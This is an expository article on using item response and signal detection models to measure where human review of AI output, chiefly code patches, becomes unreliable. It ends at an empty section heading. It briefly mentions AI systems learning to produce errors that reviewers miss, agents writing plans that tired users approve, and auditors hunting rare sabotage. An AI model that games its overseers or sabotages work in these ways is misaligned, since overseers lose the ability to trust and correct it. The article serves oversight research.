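# Measuring where human oversight of AI becomes unreliable with item difficulty models

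## Human oversight and the question of where it fails

Human oversight of AI means people monitoring, checking, correcting or overriding what an AI system produces. Law and company policy depend on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to interpret a high-risk system's outputs, avoid trusting it too readily, and overrule it when it goes wrong.

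People oversee an AI system throughout its life. During training, raters compare or score the model's outputs, and developers reward the model for producing more of what the raters preferred, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. During evaluation, people grade the model's answers or check the program that grades them. Once the model is in use, often as an agent that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, people approve its actions and review its finished work. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight at each of these stages ultimately depends on human judgement.

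Human reviewers catch some kinds of error more reliably than others. A reviewer may catch every spelling mistake in a manual and miss every error in its wiring diagrams. Anyone who relies on that reviewer needs to know which errors get through, and an overall success rate does not show this.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Code review is a convenient case because people do a lot of it and a computer can sometimes check who was right. Someone who wants to change a piece of software submits a set of edits called a patch, usually through a "pull request" to merge it into the project's main copy. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, accepts the patch or asks for changes. AI agents now write many of these patches.

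METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems graded by automatic tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any refusal: the patch failed at its core function, broke other code, or was of poor quality (METR, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that about half of the patches that had passed the automatic tests would not have been merged into the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest).

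Each maintainer here is an *overseer*, a person who judges an AI output. An *item* is one patch judged on one criterion, so "does it fix the bug?" and "is it tidy enough to keep?" are separate items even for the same patch.

An *answer key* is a set of verdicts that researchers know to be right without relying on the overseers they are studying. The obvious way to get one for code is to run the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) did this for patches that agents said made a program faster. It re-ran fixes that maintainers had rejected, and most of the claimed improvements failed. But a key can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that the tests inside a pull request check one particular change, so they can fail a correct solution that works differently. Where tests are not enough, people have to build the key by judgement. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang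 and Wang, 2026) did this for 90 patches to study AI reviewers. AI agents applied written labelling rules, each of the three authors checked 30 patches, and the first author ruled on every proposed correction. Such a key is still partly human opinion, though formed with more care than usual.

*Accuracy* is how often an overseer's verdicts match the answer key. *Consistency* is how often verdicts agree with each other, across overseers or occasions, whether or not they are right. METR also got a rough measure of consistency by asking the maintainers about 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, which shows that a single maintainer's verdict is noisy, and METR scales its results to that figure to allow for the noise. The maintainers may still have been right to reject the rest, since the original decision may have been a mistake or the project's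 standards may have risen. Verdicts that are consistent but wrong are more worrying, as when five reviewers all overlook the same flaw and so have perfect consistency but zero accuracy on that item.

*Judging difficulty* is how hard it is to reach the right verdict on an item. Average accuracy can hide differences in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer judges 1,000 patches and gets 90% right. The reviewer could be right on 882 of 900 routine patches but only 18 of 100 patches that change how the program handles simultaneous users, which is worse than tossing a coin. The average also depends on the mix of patches. If the same reviewer judged equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy would drop to 58%. Real data show a similar gap. In the study by Shi and colleagues, committees of three unassisted raters were right on 62.5% of all items but on only about 37% of those that an AI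 model had got wrong, which are the ones where a human check is worth having.

### Doing a task and judging it

Someone who could never write a sorting program can still check one by running it on a thousand lists and seeing whether they come out in order. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, calls such a check "bounded". Overseeing is easier than producing when a bounded check exists, but otherwise the judge needs the full competence of the doer. A student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it may be unable to tell whether an AI-written proof uses it properly. The paper adds that the tasks for which AI is most useful, such as research-level argument and unfamiliar problems, are the ones that lack a bounded check.

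Even in programming, the bounded check is often partial. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that unit tests, which test small pieces of a program, scale poorly in real use and may not suit the task or the user's expertise. It describes today's users as checking agents' work in tedious, manual ways.

Judging work can also be harder than doing it. An example comes from *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for studying and testing advanced AI. A model writes code, and human judges cannot tell just from reading it whether it will run, even though the model may have found it easy to write. Something similar can happen between two equally skilled people, because the person who wrote a patch knows why each line is there and the reviewer has to work it out. The writer can also get a patch right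 by luck, while the reviewer needs grounds for judging it correct.

This extra work may show up in the records of software projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. But more rounds could mean that the AI's patches were harder to judge, or only that they had more faults to fix.

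A benchmark score that shows how hard a task is to do doesn't measure how hard the result is to judge, so researchers have to measure that separately.

### Five bottlenecks

Wrong verdicts have different causes and different remedies. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argued in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want, is largely a problem about people. They write that every stage of alignment training involves human judgements, but that the cognitive and social properties of those judgements have had little study. They name five bottlenecks. The first four are that people's judgement is biased and shifts with context, their values differ and conflict, they can attend to only so much work, and their counterfactual reasoning is weak. The fifth, "expertise-limited verification", is that people cannot reliably check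 work beyond their knowledge.

Bias is the most familiar source of error. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by an overlapping group (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), lists some well-known distortions. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, a number they have just seen can pull their estimates towards it, and people tend to stop searching at the first answer that seems good enough. A code reviewer who reads an agent's confident summary before opening the patch is exposed to at least the last two. Contested values pose a different problem, because there may be no right verdict. Whether a patch's style is acceptable, unlike whether it crashes, depends partly on what the project's members care about, and an answer key for that question would only record somebody's taste.

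Human oversight can fail because people don't look closely, or at all, at what AI produces. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, AI agents alone had reviewed 59% and people alone about 10%. People can read a patch without leaving a record, so these figures overstate the neglect by an unknown amount. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that agents can increase the number of patches much faster than a project can find reviewers. It also warns that a change someone found easy to approve can look just like one that someone verified. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop looking closely at what they approve.

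Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened under different conditions. For a code reviewer, that includes predicting how a patch would behave on untested inputs and judging whether a different fix would have avoided a side effect.

Expertise-limited verification is the hardest of the five to remedy. An organisation can increase the attention each patch gets by hiring reviewers, shortening shifts or cutting the number of patches. But a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to tell a right patch from a wrong one gains little from another hour with it. People in that position judge by what they can see. Mitchell and colleagues collect several studies in which users took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In others, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would go on to do, and assumed that code was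 correct because it passed its unit tests. These shortcuts presumably work most of the time, or developers would drop them. They fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss the fault, and the developer then has no warning.

Mitchell and colleagues note that experts, too, over-rely on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. *Ascertaining Learning* adds that knowing *when* something needs checking is part of expertise, so a person who lacks it may not think to ask for help. The difficulty of judging an output therefore has to be measured relative to the reviewer's expertise. A patch to pytest, for example, may be routine for someone who maintains pytest but opaque to a capable programmer who has never seen the project.

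AISI's agenda turns these worries into research problems under the heading "systematic human error". It assumes that a model has more knowledge of the task than its human raters, and that the quality of its outputs is knowable in principle even if the raters cannot see it at the time. The problem is how to get good outputs when developers train the model on these raters' preferences. Several sub-problems concern ways to combine raters' judgements, such as giving more weight to confident or well-calibrated raters, pooling many verdicts, or letting raters talk before they decide. Others concern whether raters should question the model, use weaker AI assistants, or watch one copy of the model attack another's argument. Another is whether more time to reflect helps, given that it reduces the number of judgements people can supply. A separate part of the agenda covers auditors who look for rare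 sabotage in a stream of work that is nearly all fine, which makes it difficult to stay alert.

The agenda's stated aim is to "map and mitigate" the limits of human supervision, but its sub-problems are mostly about mitigation. Choosing among remedies is difficult without mapping those limits first, because a remedy such as pooling verdicts helps with some kinds of error and makes others worse.

### When more review does not help

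*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) critiques a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on AI safety while people review the results. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and expert agreement, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to state the rule they are using, and they give reliable feedback on writing. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which the paper calls hard to supervise. Examples include deciding what a set of experiments on weaker models implies about a stronger one, and weighing ten papers that agree only because they share an unexamined assumption.

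The argument depends on the word "systematically". If errors are random, extra reviewers tend to cancel them out. Three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time will reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. But the invented reviewer from earlier was right on only 18% of the hard patches, and a majority of three such reviewers would be right about 9% of the time, so adding reviewers makes the verdict worse. Reviewers also aren't really independent, because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they share biases. Checking only whether reviewers agree can't reveal an error they share.

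A model trained on human approval learns to produce what reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive are likely to be those that reviewers miss. People who later review its outputs then apply the same flawed judgement that the model was trained to satisfy. Mitchell and colleagues describe a version of this loop for deployed agents, in which tired users approve plans that are easy to skim and the system learns to write more of them. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. For example, an agent might give a test for deceptive behaviour a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

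This is an argument, not a measurement, and parts of it are open to dispute. The historical evidence supports both sides. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good support, but experiment and new theory eventually overturned that belief. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but reply that science corrects itself where testing is easy, and that with a dangerous AI system the test that exposes the mistake could be the catastrophe. They also grant that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch.

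Code review seems to combine a crisp question with a fuzzy one. Bowkis and colleagues give writing code for an experiment as an example of a crisp task, yet METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed a clear, automatic criterion. Bowkis and colleagues reason about how hard each of their examples is to supervise but do not measure it. They suggest starting with tasks that experts can judge easily and non-experts cannot, so that the experts' verdicts can serve as the answer key.

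### What psychometrics offers

Psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities and attitudes through tests and ratings, has long dealt with unreliable judges. Suppose two candidates write essays on different questions, and each essay is marked by a different examiner, one of whom is strict. The raw marks mix the candidate's skill with the difficulty of the question and the severity of the examiner. Given enough overlap between candidates, questions and examiners, psychometric models can estimate each of these separately. One family of these models, item response theory, places people and questions on a single scale. AI oversight also involves imperfect raters and unequal tasks, but here the overseer can be treated as the candidate, with each patch as a question and each verdict as an answer that may be wrong. This fits the view in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of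 AI systems that do science, that human oversight is another stage of checking whose own reliability must be established. The analogy is limited because many AI outputs have no answer key, which an exam board usually has for its questions.

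## Item response models with the overseer as the person tested

An item response model gives the probability that a particular person answers a particular question correctly. When the overseer is that person, a correct answer is a verdict that matches the answer key. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats people who label images, music and text as test takers, and their labelling tasks as test items.

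The data fit in a table with one row per overseer and one column per item. A cell holds 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing if that overseer never judged that item. (Graded scores, where some raters are more severe than others, need a different family of models.)

### The Rasch model and its extensions

The simplest model dates from 1960 and carries the name of Georg Rasch. Each overseer has an ability, written θ (theta), and each item has a judging difficulty, written b. The chance P of a right verdict is

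P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability P of a right verdict depends only on the gap between the overseer's ability and the item's difficulty. An overseer whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. The units are logits, or log-odds. The odds of a right verdict are P/(1 − P), and each extra logit of ability multiplies them by e, or about 2.7.

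When two overseers judge the same item, the ratio of their odds of being right is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the item's difficulty cancels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, points out that this lets an analyst compare people who judged different items, provided the items are on one scale and the model fits. Overseers' abilities likewise cancel when the analyst compares items. If 40 overseers got exactly one of two patches right, 30 of them patch A and 10 patch B, then B is harder than A by ln(30/10), or 1.1 logits, regardless of those overseers' abilities.

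Under the Rasch model every item separates strong overseers from weak ones equally sharply. Real items vary. A patch with a subtle locking error may split experts from novices almost perfectly, while a patch whose verdict depends on noticing one stray character may not. The two-parameter model therefore gives each item a discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

With a = 2, an overseer one logit above the item's difficulty is right 88% of the time, and one who is a logit below it is right 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. Van der Linden's *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* traces this model to work by Frederic Lord in 1952, and its three-parameter extension to Allan Birnbaum in 1968.

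Birnbaum's extra parameter deals with guessing. In both models so far, accuracy falls towards zero as items get harder, but someone who must either accept or reject a patch can toss a coin and be right half the time. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

One way to read the formula is that the overseer works out the right verdict with probability σ(a(θ − b)) and otherwise guesses, with probability c of being right. The value of c would be about 0.25 for a four-option question and 0.5 for an accept-or-reject verdict. This floor on accuracy also changes the meaning of b. For an accept-or-reject verdict, an overseer whose ability equals the item's difficulty is now right 75% of the time, halfway between the floor and certainty.

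Take an overseer with θ = 1, and items with a = 1 and c = 0.5:

| Judging difficulty b | Chance of a right verdict |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.56 |

At b = 3, the overseer works out the answer only 12% of the time, so the verdict is little more accurate than a random guess.

### Deriving the reliability limit

The *reliability limit* is the judging difficulty beyond which an overseer's chance of a right verdict falls below a stated level. Suppose an organisation needs 80% accuracy from the overseer in the table. Setting P to 0.8 gives

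0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5σ(1 − b), so σ(1 − b) = 0.6.

Inverting the logistic function gives 1 − b = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and therefore b = 0.595. This overseer meets the standard on items easier than 0.595 and misses it on harder ones. For any required accuracy t above the floor, the limit is

b = θ − (1/a) ln((t − c)/(1 − t)).

The limit rises one for one with the overseer's ability and falls sharply as the required accuracy rises. The same overseer's limit drops to −0.39 at a required accuracy of 90% and to −1.20 at 95%. To judge items of difficulty 0.595 with 95% accuracy, an overseer would need an ability of about 2.8.

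The 80% limit also depends on an item's discrimination, a. It is 0.19 for items with a = 0.5, 0.595 for items with a = 1, and 0.80 for items with a = 2. A difficulty map with a single line per overseer is therefore accurate only if all its items discriminate about equally. Otherwise, the map needs a separate line for each level of discrimination, or it should mark items by predicted accuracy instead.

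### Errors that persuade

With c = 0.5 and a positive a, the model cannot predict accuracy below 50% at any ability or difficulty. Yet the invented reviewer of the previous section was right on only 18% of patches that changed how a program handles simultaneous users, and the three-person committees that Shi and colleagues studied were right on about 37% of the items that an AI model had got wrong. An analyst who fits a floor of 0.5 to such items will estimate very high difficulties and predict accuracy near 50%. This error is dangerous because pooling verdicts is harmless at 50% accuracy but lowers accuracy further at 18%.

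Removing the floor allows accuracy below one half, but wrongly ties it to low ability. In the Rasch model, an overseer of very low ability is wrong almost every time, whereas ignorance alone would only reduce accuracy to chance. To do worse than chance, an overseer has to be misled by something in the item, such as a confident explanation or a test suite that passes without testing for the fault.

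Another well-known model, GLAD, attributes below-chance accuracy to the person. *Whose Vote Should Count More*, a 2009 paper on labelling images, introduced it to estimate each labeller's expertise, each image's difficulty and the correct label together. GLAD multiplies ability by the item's easiness instead of subtracting difficulty from ability. As *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out, accuracy then tends to 0.5 as items get harder. Accuracy can therefore fall below 0.5 only if the labeller's ability is negative. *CleanPatrick* (2025), which uses a version of GLAD to find faulty images in a dataset, treats a negative ability as a possible sign of an adversarial annotator. That interpretation may suit anonymous online labelling, but it is a poor explanation of the errors of a conscientious maintainer who does well on most patches and badly on one persuasive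 kind.

### Sensitivity and bias

The remedy is to treat rejecting flawed outputs and accepting sound ones as separate kinds of correct judgment, because an overseer may be good at one and bad at the other.

Signal detection theory separates an overseer's ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones from their general readiness to reject outputs. A *hit* is the rejection of a flawed output, and a *false alarm* is the rejection of a sound one. The theory assumes that the overseer forms an impression of how wrong each output looks and rejects it when that impression passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the average distance between the impressions of flawed and sound outputs. *Bias* is where the overseer sets the threshold. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* makes the same distinction for people judging whether statements are true, separating their knowledge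 about the statements from their tendency to answer "true" regardless of content.

Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias k = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

A positive k means reluctance to reject. Three invented reviewers show why the distinction matters:

| Reviewer | Flawed patches rejected (H) | Sound patches rejected (F) | Sensitivity d′ | Bias k |
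|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Misled | 20% | 40% | −0.59 | 0.55 |
| Uninformed | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.28 |

The lenient reviewer and the misled reviewer are both 20% accurate on flawed patches, but they need different remedies. The lenient reviewer can tell sound patches from flawed ones to some extent but sets the threshold for rejection too high. Moving that threshold to the neutral point would bring accuracy to about 66% on both flawed and sound patches. Moving the threshold would not correct the misled reviewer's judgment, because flawed patches look better to that reviewer than sound ones. The misled reviewer needs different evidence, such as a test that exposes the fault.

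A reviewer who learns nothing from the patches and accepts nine in ten of them is right on 90% of sound patches and 10% of flawed ones. A fixed floor of 0.5 is correct only if uninformed reviewers accept and reject equally often, and they will accept more often where most outputs are fine and approval is the default.

Overall accuracy can hide all of this. If 90% of patches are sound, the lenient reviewer is right 87.5% of the time but misses four out of five flaws.

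Signal detection theory in this basic form has no difficulty for individual items. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, put difficulty back. Their interest is industrial inspection, where the rare label, the defect, is the one that matters. In their model each annotator has a separate ability for each true class, and each item has a separate difficulty for each class it might belong to. In the terms used here:

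- for a flawed output, the chance of rejecting it is σ(θ_flawed − b_flawed);
- for a sound output, the chance of accepting it is σ(θ_sound − b_sound).

The model sets no floor on accuracy, so its estimate of accuracy on persuasive flaws can fall as low as needed to fit the data. Each overseer has one ability for catching flaws and another for recognising good work. The sum of the two tracks sensitivity, and the difference tracks bias. A strict overseer, for example, scores high on flawed outputs and low on sound ones. Each ability also has its own reliability limit, the difficulty at which accuracy falls to a chosen level. With no floor, the 80% limit for flaws is θ_flawed − ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 logits below the overseer's ability to catch them.

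A model with one ability per person can partly imitate this by giving flawed items higher difficulties, but that fails when overseers differ in bias. Suppose one reviewer catches 20% of flaws and accepts 95% of sound patches, while another catches 60% and accepts 70%. The first is better on sound patches and the second on flawed ones, so no single ranking is right for both. Singer and colleagues prove a related result for GLAD, which assumes that a person's accuracy on an item is the same whichever class the item belongs to. On 33 crowdsourcing datasets, their own model recovered a larger share of rare-class items than any of four alternatives and had competitive accuracy averaged over the classes.

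They also work out when majority voting succeeds in a large crowd whose members judge independently. The crowd must be accurate enough on sound items and flawed items separately. In the worst case, where some members are always wrong about flawed items and the rest are right about them 75% of the time, the competent members must make up more than two thirds of the crowd, however good the crowd is at recognising sound work.

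Item response models also need care when raters pick the better of two outputs, as they often do in preference training, instead of accepting or rejecting one. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, point out that signal detection theory explicitly models a forced choice among alternatives, while item response theory does not. They extend signal detection theory to items of unknown difficulty and apply it to visually impaired people performing face-perception tasks.

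### Negative discrimination and unreachable items

A persuasive item can still have positive discrimination. If 10% of novices and 40% of experts catch the flaw, for example, accuracy is low in both groups, but the experts still do better. Negative discrimination means that the better an overseer does on other items, the worse they do on this one.

The most likely explanation is a wrong answer key. If the strongest reviewers keep rejecting a patch that the key marks as sound, someone should look at the patch again. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an audit of nine AI benchmarks that used a similar test, flagging questions that correlated negatively with each other or with the total score. On the benchmark where this method worked best, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. Some had incorrect keys, and others had ambiguous wording or graders that rejected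 "$7.00" when the expected answer was "7". *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the faulty 8.8% of questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second among eleven models.

An item with a correct answer key can also have negative discrimination. Experts may rely on a convention that nearly always holds but fails in this one patch, while a novice who doesn't know the convention runs the code and sees the crash. Or the item may depend on some other skill. Analysts should therefore inspect an item with negative discrimination before deleting it, because it could be the trap that an organisation most needs to know about. They should also check their software. The models of Wullschleger and colleagues, like many others, allow only positive discriminations, so a reversed item would presumably get a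 discrimination near zero and look uninformative rather than reversed.

Even the most able overseer cannot reliably judge some items. For example, an overseer who sees only a patch cannot tell whether it breaks a private system that depends on it. A four-parameter model accounts for this by setting a ceiling below 1 on the probability of a correct verdict. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites earlier work that used this ceiling to score whether a question is answerable. In oversight, a low ceiling would mean that hiring better overseers would not help until they had more information.

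### Estimating the parameters and fixing the scale

Analysts cannot observe θ, a, b or c directly, so they estimate them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed table of right and wrong verdicts most probable. For each filled cell, the model gives the probability of the observed verdict, which is P if the verdict was right and 1 − P if it was wrong. A computer multiplies these probabilities and adjusts the parameters until the product is as large as possible. Empty cells do not affect the product.

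*Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching module, explains that estimating every overseer's ability and every item's parameters together biases the item parameters, especially discrimination. Each new overseer adds another unknown ability, so collecting more overseers never fully removes the bias. The usual solution is marginal maximum likelihood, which Briggs describes in *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*. The analyst assumes that abilities follow some distribution in the population, typically a bell curve, and averages over it instead of estimating each person's ability. The analyst can then estimate individual abilities with the item parameters held fixed. Bayesian methods put prior distributions on all the parameters, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle when data are sparse.

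Analysts have to choose where zero falls on the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged. *AUDITA* (2026), which places humans and AI models on one scale for questions about audio clips, sets the average ability to zero. The two-parameter model also requires a choice of unit, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts usually set the standard deviation of ability to 1.

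If zero is the average of one company's reviewers, an ability of 1 means one unit above that average. So a second company's reliability limit of 0.6 may describe much harder or much easier items than the first company's 0.6. Comparing the two limits requires some overseers or some items in common.

Models with more parameters are harder to estimate from the same data. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted each model to six datasets, once with the answer key and once without it, and checked how well the estimates agreed. Annotators' abilities agreed closely on all but one dataset. Agreement was less consistent for item difficulties, worse for discriminations, and worst for the guessing floor. The floor is hard to estimate even with a key, because the only informative verdicts come from people whose ability is far below the item's difficulty, and most panels include few such people.

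### How many verdicts an estimate needs

For the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about

1 / √(Σ p(1 − p)),

where p is each overseer's chance of being right on the item and the sum runs over the overseers who judged it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the formula for a person's ability, with difficulties already known. The version for difficulty, with abilities known, follows because the model depends only on the gap between the two.

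The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so a verdict gives the most information about an item's difficulty when the overseer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Even then, three overseers give a standard error of 1/√0.75, or 1.15 logits, and fifty give 0.28. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so with three overseers it spans about four and a half logits, more than the whole range of difficulties in the worked example. At p = 0.5, there is also a one in four chance that all three overseers are right or all three are wrong. The maximum likelihood estimate is then infinite, and a usable estimate requires a prior.

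Guessing makes the difficulty estimates even less precise. With a floor of 0.5 and ability equal to difficulty, each verdict carries a third of the information it would carry in the Rasch model, because many right verdicts are luck. The standard errors rise to 2.0 logits with three overseers and 0.49 with fifty. If three overseers with θ = 1 judge an item and its estimated difficulty is 0.595, exactly at the 80% limit, difficulties within one standard error of that estimate correspond to true accuracies from 59% to 96%. Three overseers are therefore too few to determine which side of the limit this item is on.

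The average difficulty of a group of items can be estimated much more precisely than the difficulty of a single item. Suppose three overseers judge each of 40 patches that all change how a program handles simultaneous users. Under the best-case Rasch assumptions, the standard error of the group's average difficulty is 1.15/√40, or 0.18. If the patches' true difficulties also vary with a standard deviation of 1, sampling only 40 of them raises the standard error for the average of all such patches to about 0.24. That is precise enough to tell whether this kind of patch is beyond a reviewer's limit by half a logit or more. Most oversight datasets have only a handful of verdicts per item, so they can be used to estimate the difficulty of kinds of task but not of single outputs. Models that predict difficulty from an item's features also pool information across similar items.

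The choice of items matters as much as their number. If a reviewer gets 98% of a test set right, the result shows almost nothing about where the failures begin. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about AI benchmarks, which lose their precision once the best models can answer every question. To locate an overseer's limit, a study needs items near that limit, including many that the overseer will get wrong.

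### When the hard items go to the best people

Projects rarely assign reviews at random. If the lead sends the hardest patches to the strongest reviewer, that reviewer's raw accuracy will look ordinary. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example with two AI systems. One has an ability of 2.0 and faces items of difficulty 1.0, while the other has an ability of −0.5 and faces items of difficulty −1.5. With a discrimination of 1, both score about 73%, though their abilities differ by 2.5 logits. An item response model can distinguish the two systems if other systems have attempted both sets of items, because those results show which set is harder.

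Kang simulated this problem in settings modelled on language benchmarks, drug trials, self-driving cars and security software, and compared rankings by simple average with rankings from the two-parameter model. Kang scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect. Both methods scored 1.00 when every cell of the table was filled. In the security setting, with a third of the cells empty and some products facing mostly easy or mostly hard attacks, averaging fell to 0.81 and the item response model stayed at 1.00. Kang then tested 150 combinations of the share of empty cells and the spread of difficulty. In the worst combination, with 70% of cells empty and difficulties spanning five logits, averaging fell to 0.24, while the item response model never dropped below 0.99 in any combination.

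The simulation favors the item response model because Kang generated the data from the two-parameter model itself. Kang acknowledges this and calls for tests on real data. The simulation also had 100 to 1,000 trials in each filled cell, whereas an overseer normally gives one verdict per item. The worst case in the sweep had ten systems, ten items and 30 filled cells, or 3,000 outcomes at 100 trials per cell. With one verdict per cell there would be 30 outcomes from which to estimate ten abilities, ten difficulties and ten discriminations, too few for any method to recover the order almost perfectly.

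The weakness of averaging is the more robust finding, since it requires only that difficulty varies and that assignment depends on difficulty. When Kang emptied cells at random instead, the damage was much smaller, with a worst score of 0.77. An organisation that can assign some reviews at random therefore gets much of the benefit without a model.

### Testing the assumptions

*Neural Network Copulas for Generating Synthetic Test Data Preserving Psychometric Properties* lists the core assumptions of the two-parameter model: one underlying trait, independence between answers once ability is known, and a chance of success that rises with ability. Negative discrimination violates the third assumption. In oversight, the other two are at least as questionable, and so is the further assumption that abilities and difficulties stay constant.

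A one-dimensional model assumes that a single ability governs all verdicts, so overseers should rank in the same order on every kind of item, apart from noise. A pytest maintainer and a scikit-learn maintainer will very probably each outperform the other on patches to their own project, which would violate this assumption. Analysts can test it by estimating abilities separately for each kind of item and checking whether the rankings agree. If the rankings differ, analysts can build a separate scale for each domain or use a model in which ability has several components. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, also describe models in which a person either has or lacks each of several skills, and an item may require all of them. Such a model could suit a patch that overseers can judge only if they know both the programming language and the project.

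Standard item response models assume that items are independent, meaning that once ability and difficulty are accounted for, an error on one item doesn't help predict an error on another. This is unlikely to hold for patches from the same agent with the same style of reassuring summary, or for several criteria applied to the same patch. Analysts can look for pairs of items whose leftover errors are correlated. Ignoring these correlations makes estimates look more precise than they are. If a reviewer judges ten batches of ten related patches, and the leftover errors within a batch correlate at 0.2, the 100 verdicts provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones.

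*Stable difficulty.* Truong and colleagues write that human testing and AI benchmarking both developed on the assumption that ability stays fixed during the evaluation, and that this assumption is breaking down in both. Overseers tire, and they learn how a particular AI system tends to behave. Developers update the system, and it then makes different kinds of errors. An item's difficulty also depends on what the overseer has available. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, note that when an AI model works inside a supporting program, its measured ability partly reflects that program. By the same reasoning, a reviewer with an AI assistant is a different test taker from the same reviewer alone. Researchers can check for stability by giving a fixed set of items to comparable overseers at intervals and under each working arrangement, then seeing whether the items' difficulties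 change.

All these checks work only if each item has a right answer. Truong and colleagues exclude safety evaluation from their framework because the correct response can depend on context and values. A difficulty estimate for such items would partly measure disagreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

An older dispute concerns whether these scales measure anything the way a ruler measures length. The logit scale treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. Stanford AIMS Lab cites the psychologists Joel Michell and Andrew Kyngdon, who object that this regularity belongs to the statistical model's parameters and that nobody has shown it in the people tested. A direct test would need each person's probability of answering each item correctly, which nobody can observe because a person who sees the same item twice remembers it. Researchers can run this test on AI systems,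 since an AI model with no memory between runs can answer the same question a thousand times, but they can't run it on human overseers. The cautious approach is to trust the order of items and the predicted accuracies, and to put little weight on exact distances.

### What "ability" means

Jo and Wilson object that ability in item response theory is a hidden quantity that exists only within a chosen model, and that people may mistake it for accuracy. Two test takers with the same score can get different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. Suppose two overseers judge the same two patches and each gets a different one right. The two-parameter model gives the higher ability to the one who was right on the more discriminating patch, and the other could reasonably object to losing a contract over that difference.

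Jo and Wilson reply that plain averaging also rests on a theory, which its users seldom state. Averaging assumes that every item is equally informative about the person and that errors are random noise unrelated to ability. Stanford AIMS Lab adds that, among models that depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, the total score captures everything about a person's ability only if the Rasch model is true. Someone who reports only an average is relying on an item response model they haven't checked. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state their theory and, where possible, to check whether their conclusions hold under a different one.

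The objection matters less for oversight than for ranking people, because the reliability limit is a prediction about accuracy that analysts can test. If the model puts a reviewer's 80% limit at a difficulty of 0.595, an analyst can set aside some of that reviewer's verdicts on items near that difficulty, fit the model without them, and check what share of those verdicts were right. A share near 80% supports the limit, whatever "ability" turns out to be, but a share of 55% means the limit is wrong, even if the model fits the rest of the data well.

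## Rater-effect models, with and without an answer key

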